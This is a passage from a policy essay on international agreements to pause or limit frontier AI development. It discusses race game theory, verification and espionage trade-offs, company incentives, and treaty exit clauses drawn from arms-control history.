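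A government that believed this would see a limit on AI research as giving up its victory. Daley concedes that a leading country with this belief would have no reason to accept even monitoring, although the country behind might welcome it. The ABM Treaty is a weak precedent for this case, because neither superpower expected a few months' lead in missile defence to decide the Cold War permanently.

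One reply is that the lead would not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competitors in AI soon catch up, so a country that sacrifices safety for speed accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit. Espionage could help them catch up. But most of this evidence comes from years when humans did the research, and self-improving systems might let a leader stay ahead.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even a much more advanced country could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. It could never fully test a plan to destroy all the rival's weapons, and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering a bomb. If he is right, a country could keep a technological lead without gaining control of the world.

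The leader also can't be certain of staying ahead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out in Lawfare that coming second could mean annihilation if the winner achieved unassailable military dominance. Racing is a gamble for both sides because losing is worse when the winner gains more, though a country that is already ahead may still think its chances are good enough.

### When both sides fear losing control

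The best reason for the leader in an AI race to stop is that it might lose control of the technology before it could benefit from winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this fear would outweigh the attraction of winning. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*.

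In a simplified version with two equally capable states, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races while the other pauses wins 90% of the time. (The 90% is only for illustration.) Racing alone is then worth

0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.765 − 0.135*C*.

The other results follow in the same way:

| Your choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

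Whatever its rival does, a state does better to race if *C* is below about 2 and to pause if *C* is above about 22. In the wide range between those values, both governments would like to pause, but each wants to do so only if the other does too. An agreement would be most useful in this range.

The lower threshold also depends on how badly the loser fares. If the loser still gets 0.3, because the winner shares some benefits or has less power to dominate, the threshold falls from about 2 to 1.1. In Roussel and colleagues' full model, there is also more room for a pause when the winner's advantage is smaller and when states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. But unequal states may choose differently. A leader that fears catastrophe might pause while a less worried rival races to overtake it.

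Nobody can measure *C*, so governments will act on their beliefs about it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. That opposition may put pressure on the US government, but it is little evidence of how Trump or Xi weighs the risk. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their model is a good answer to the claim that a pause could never be in a state's interest, but it can't show that either government believes a pause is in its interest.

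A government unwilling to slow down might still want warning of what its rival is doing. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size and let each other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but they would have fewer surprises to respond to. The deal is more modest than a limit on improvement, but China might see it as spying. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Soviet Union considered attempts to monitor military activities without disarmament "tantamount to espionage".

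### What monitoring gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show when the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing weaknesses rules out a deal. Inspectors have to see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it has learned by attacking or building weapons. For example, deterring cheating might require an 80% chance of detection, while any inspection that gave more than a 60% chance would expose serious military weaknesses. No level of monitoring would satisfy both sides. If a new method raised the safe level to 90%, they could agree on any level from 80% to 90%.

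In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if monitoring compliance reveals nothing else of military value, no matter how tempting cheating is. The states save the cost of an arms race and can share the savings. This is only partly encouraging for AI, because the model assumes that one side can offer the other enough to make restraint worthwhile. It is hard to imagine what China could offer an American government that expected permanent supremacy.

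Iraq shows how badly the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets can turn out. Before the 2003 war, the security office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who investigated it could have learned information that would help his enemies kill or overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections although it no longer had the weapons, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had them.

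How much inspections would expose depends largely on which other secrets are kept at the same site. Under the 2015 deal, Iran gave inspectors extensive access to enrichment plants and other non-military nuclear sites, but not routine access to military bases, where inspections might have revealed targets for bombing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that AI inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using a model. The same data centre may also serve retailers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

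AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes a much more relaxed view. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to messages, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records. The article argues that inspectors would do the companies little harm because employees take secrets with them when they change firms, and foreign spies can steal the rest.

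That might be true of many secrets, but it would be an awkward argument to make to a government trying to stop such theft. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also gives reason for doubt. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" but later decided it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors could have visited sensitive American factories. The two sides settled for narrower inspections.

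### Why better monitoring may not settle the argument

Daley argues that better technology can make the problem worse, although it may let a country verify more while intruding less. Even if a company reports only that its training runs stayed within a limit, a long series of reports may reveal how often it runs experiments. Reports of chip failures may show how reliable its computers are. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, data on electricity use and job advertisements, and store everything until better AI systems can learn more from it.

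A country that fears inspections will be used for spying will hand over less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it helps both inspectors and spies.

Daley draws here on Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a history of the nuclear test ban negotiations. Scientists can estimate how small an explosion a network will detect, but governments have to decide how much of the remaining risk they will tolerate, as they did in 1963 when they argued over whether to have three inspections or seven. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a country could muffle a test by decoupling, while supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what would happen to a country caught trying.

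A 1993 journal article, also titled *The politics of verification*, goes further and blames the slow progress on several American administrations that did not want to restrict testing. Negotiators of AI limits would face the same argument over how large a secret training run they must be able to detect, and how soon. The public would have trouble telling which objections identified real weaknesses and which were excuses.

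Daley's remedy is "filterability". Designers would separate the signal that shows compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. The INF Treaty offers two good small-scale precedents. American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory that would identify banned missiles without revealing technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside.

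Researchers have tested ways to disclose less about AI in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that such techniques would withstand a hostile state. They also suit limits on computation better than limits on training methods. A secure meter could, in principle, report that a training run stayed below 10^24 operations without revealing the code. But an inspector or a trusted AI system has to examine a new training method to judge whether it is forbidden, and that method may be what the company most wants to protect.

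### Private companies and a product everyone uses

The earlier limits mostly applied to work that governments ran or paid for. American companies built missiles and interceptors, but the government was their customer, and Congress could stop a missile defence test by refusing to fund it. Iran's centrifuge engineers worked in a state programme. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison as saying that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development and are competing for first place.

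These companies sell general-purpose models to hospitals, banks, software firms and armies. A limit on improving the models would therefore reduce the value of businesses far outside defence and threaten more people's savings than any test ban did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

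Yet some companies may want a limit that also binds their competitors. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which AI might be safer if everyone slowed down, but anyone who slowed down alone would risk losing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. A common limit would let the leading companies keep selling their existing models without fear that a rival would overtake them. But people can support having the option of a limit without wanting to use it now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the employees calling for ways to pace AI did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

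In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A voluntary agreement could conflict with American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. A government limit would avoid much of that problem, and the federal government can act quickly. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. But these measures restricted access to finished models and did not limit research inside the companies.

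Restricting the research itself would raise harder legal questions. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled, in a case about encryption software, that the constitutional right to free speech covers source code, although the government may regulate what code does. MIRI's draft treaty would require laws that stop a professor from publishing or teaching certain methods. Such a law would probably be harder to defend than one that required a licence for large training runs.

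China's government could probably impose such rules more easily than the United States could. The Carnegie Endowment notes that it already requires companies to register and test models. But Coe and Vaynman expect closed societies to be harder for outsiders to monitor, so China might have more trouble convincing others that it was enforcing the rules.

Companies and governments would also have to decide how to treat safety research. AI Frontiers would allow training that makes models harder to misuse, as long as it does not greatly increase their abilities. But a model that follows instructions more reliably may also be a better researcher. Britain and France gave up their proposed exception for safety tests in the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI negotiators would find it harder to give up safety research, because doing more of it is one of the main reasons to slow down.

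### Leaving, and what a country takes with it

Governments usually insist on a way out of arms control agreements, in case their circumstances change. Finke surveyed exit clauses in arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. The clauses mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

| Agreement | Notice | Has a member used the exit? |
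|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan, in 1934 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States, in 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | No |
| START I, 1991 | 6 months | No |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | No, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | No |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months | |

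Finke's agreement would limit the computing power used in training. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it gives companies a date to prepare for. They could build data centres and plan large training runs in advance, much as Iran prepared to make advanced centrifuges while it was still under limits.

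He chose four months' notice so that, if a state outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members could respond before it built a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. This notice period would be shorter than those in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

Four months seems reasonable for that purpose, but it would give members much less protection from one another. After the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, Russia had more than two years before the first American long-range interceptors were in place. An AI power that left an agreement could take many of the chips already running existing models in its data centres and switch them to training almost at once, so its rivals might get little warning beyond the notice period.

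It could also start early in secret. At the threefold annual gain that MIRI cites, four months of research would cut the computing needed for a given capability by

1 − (1/3)^(4/12) ≈ 31%.

At twice that rate of progress, the cut would be about 52%. A longer notice period would give the other members more time to prepare, but it would also give a dishonest member more time to work ahead.

Members would need to respond quickly to cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The record is mixed. President Reagan abandoned the SALT limits over Soviet violations, but he stayed in the ABM Treaty while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the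 model is too late to serve as a warning. He suggests responses that members could escalate gradually, such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes an unusual deterrent: a public agreement that defectors should lose more than they gained, which a future superintelligence might learn of and enforce against its own creators. This would work only if the creators had built a system that cared about such promises, and a government reckless enough to cheat might not have done so.

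A country that left an agreement would keep any methods it had discovered, just as Iran's engineers kept their experience with advanced centrifuges. Iran had to build machines to use what it knew, but an AI training method may be a short piece of code that a country with enough chips could use immediately. A departing country would also keep what its inspectors had learned about its rivals, so a lagging member could join, inspect the leader's laboratories and leave better off.

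The members could discourage each other from leaving by controlling the chips as well as the knowledge. Finke mentions proposals to give each country a key to the others' AI infrastructure, which it could withhold to halt their work. He does not assume such controls will exist. Without them, he expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations, which would be a weak restraint on a government that thought it was about to win.
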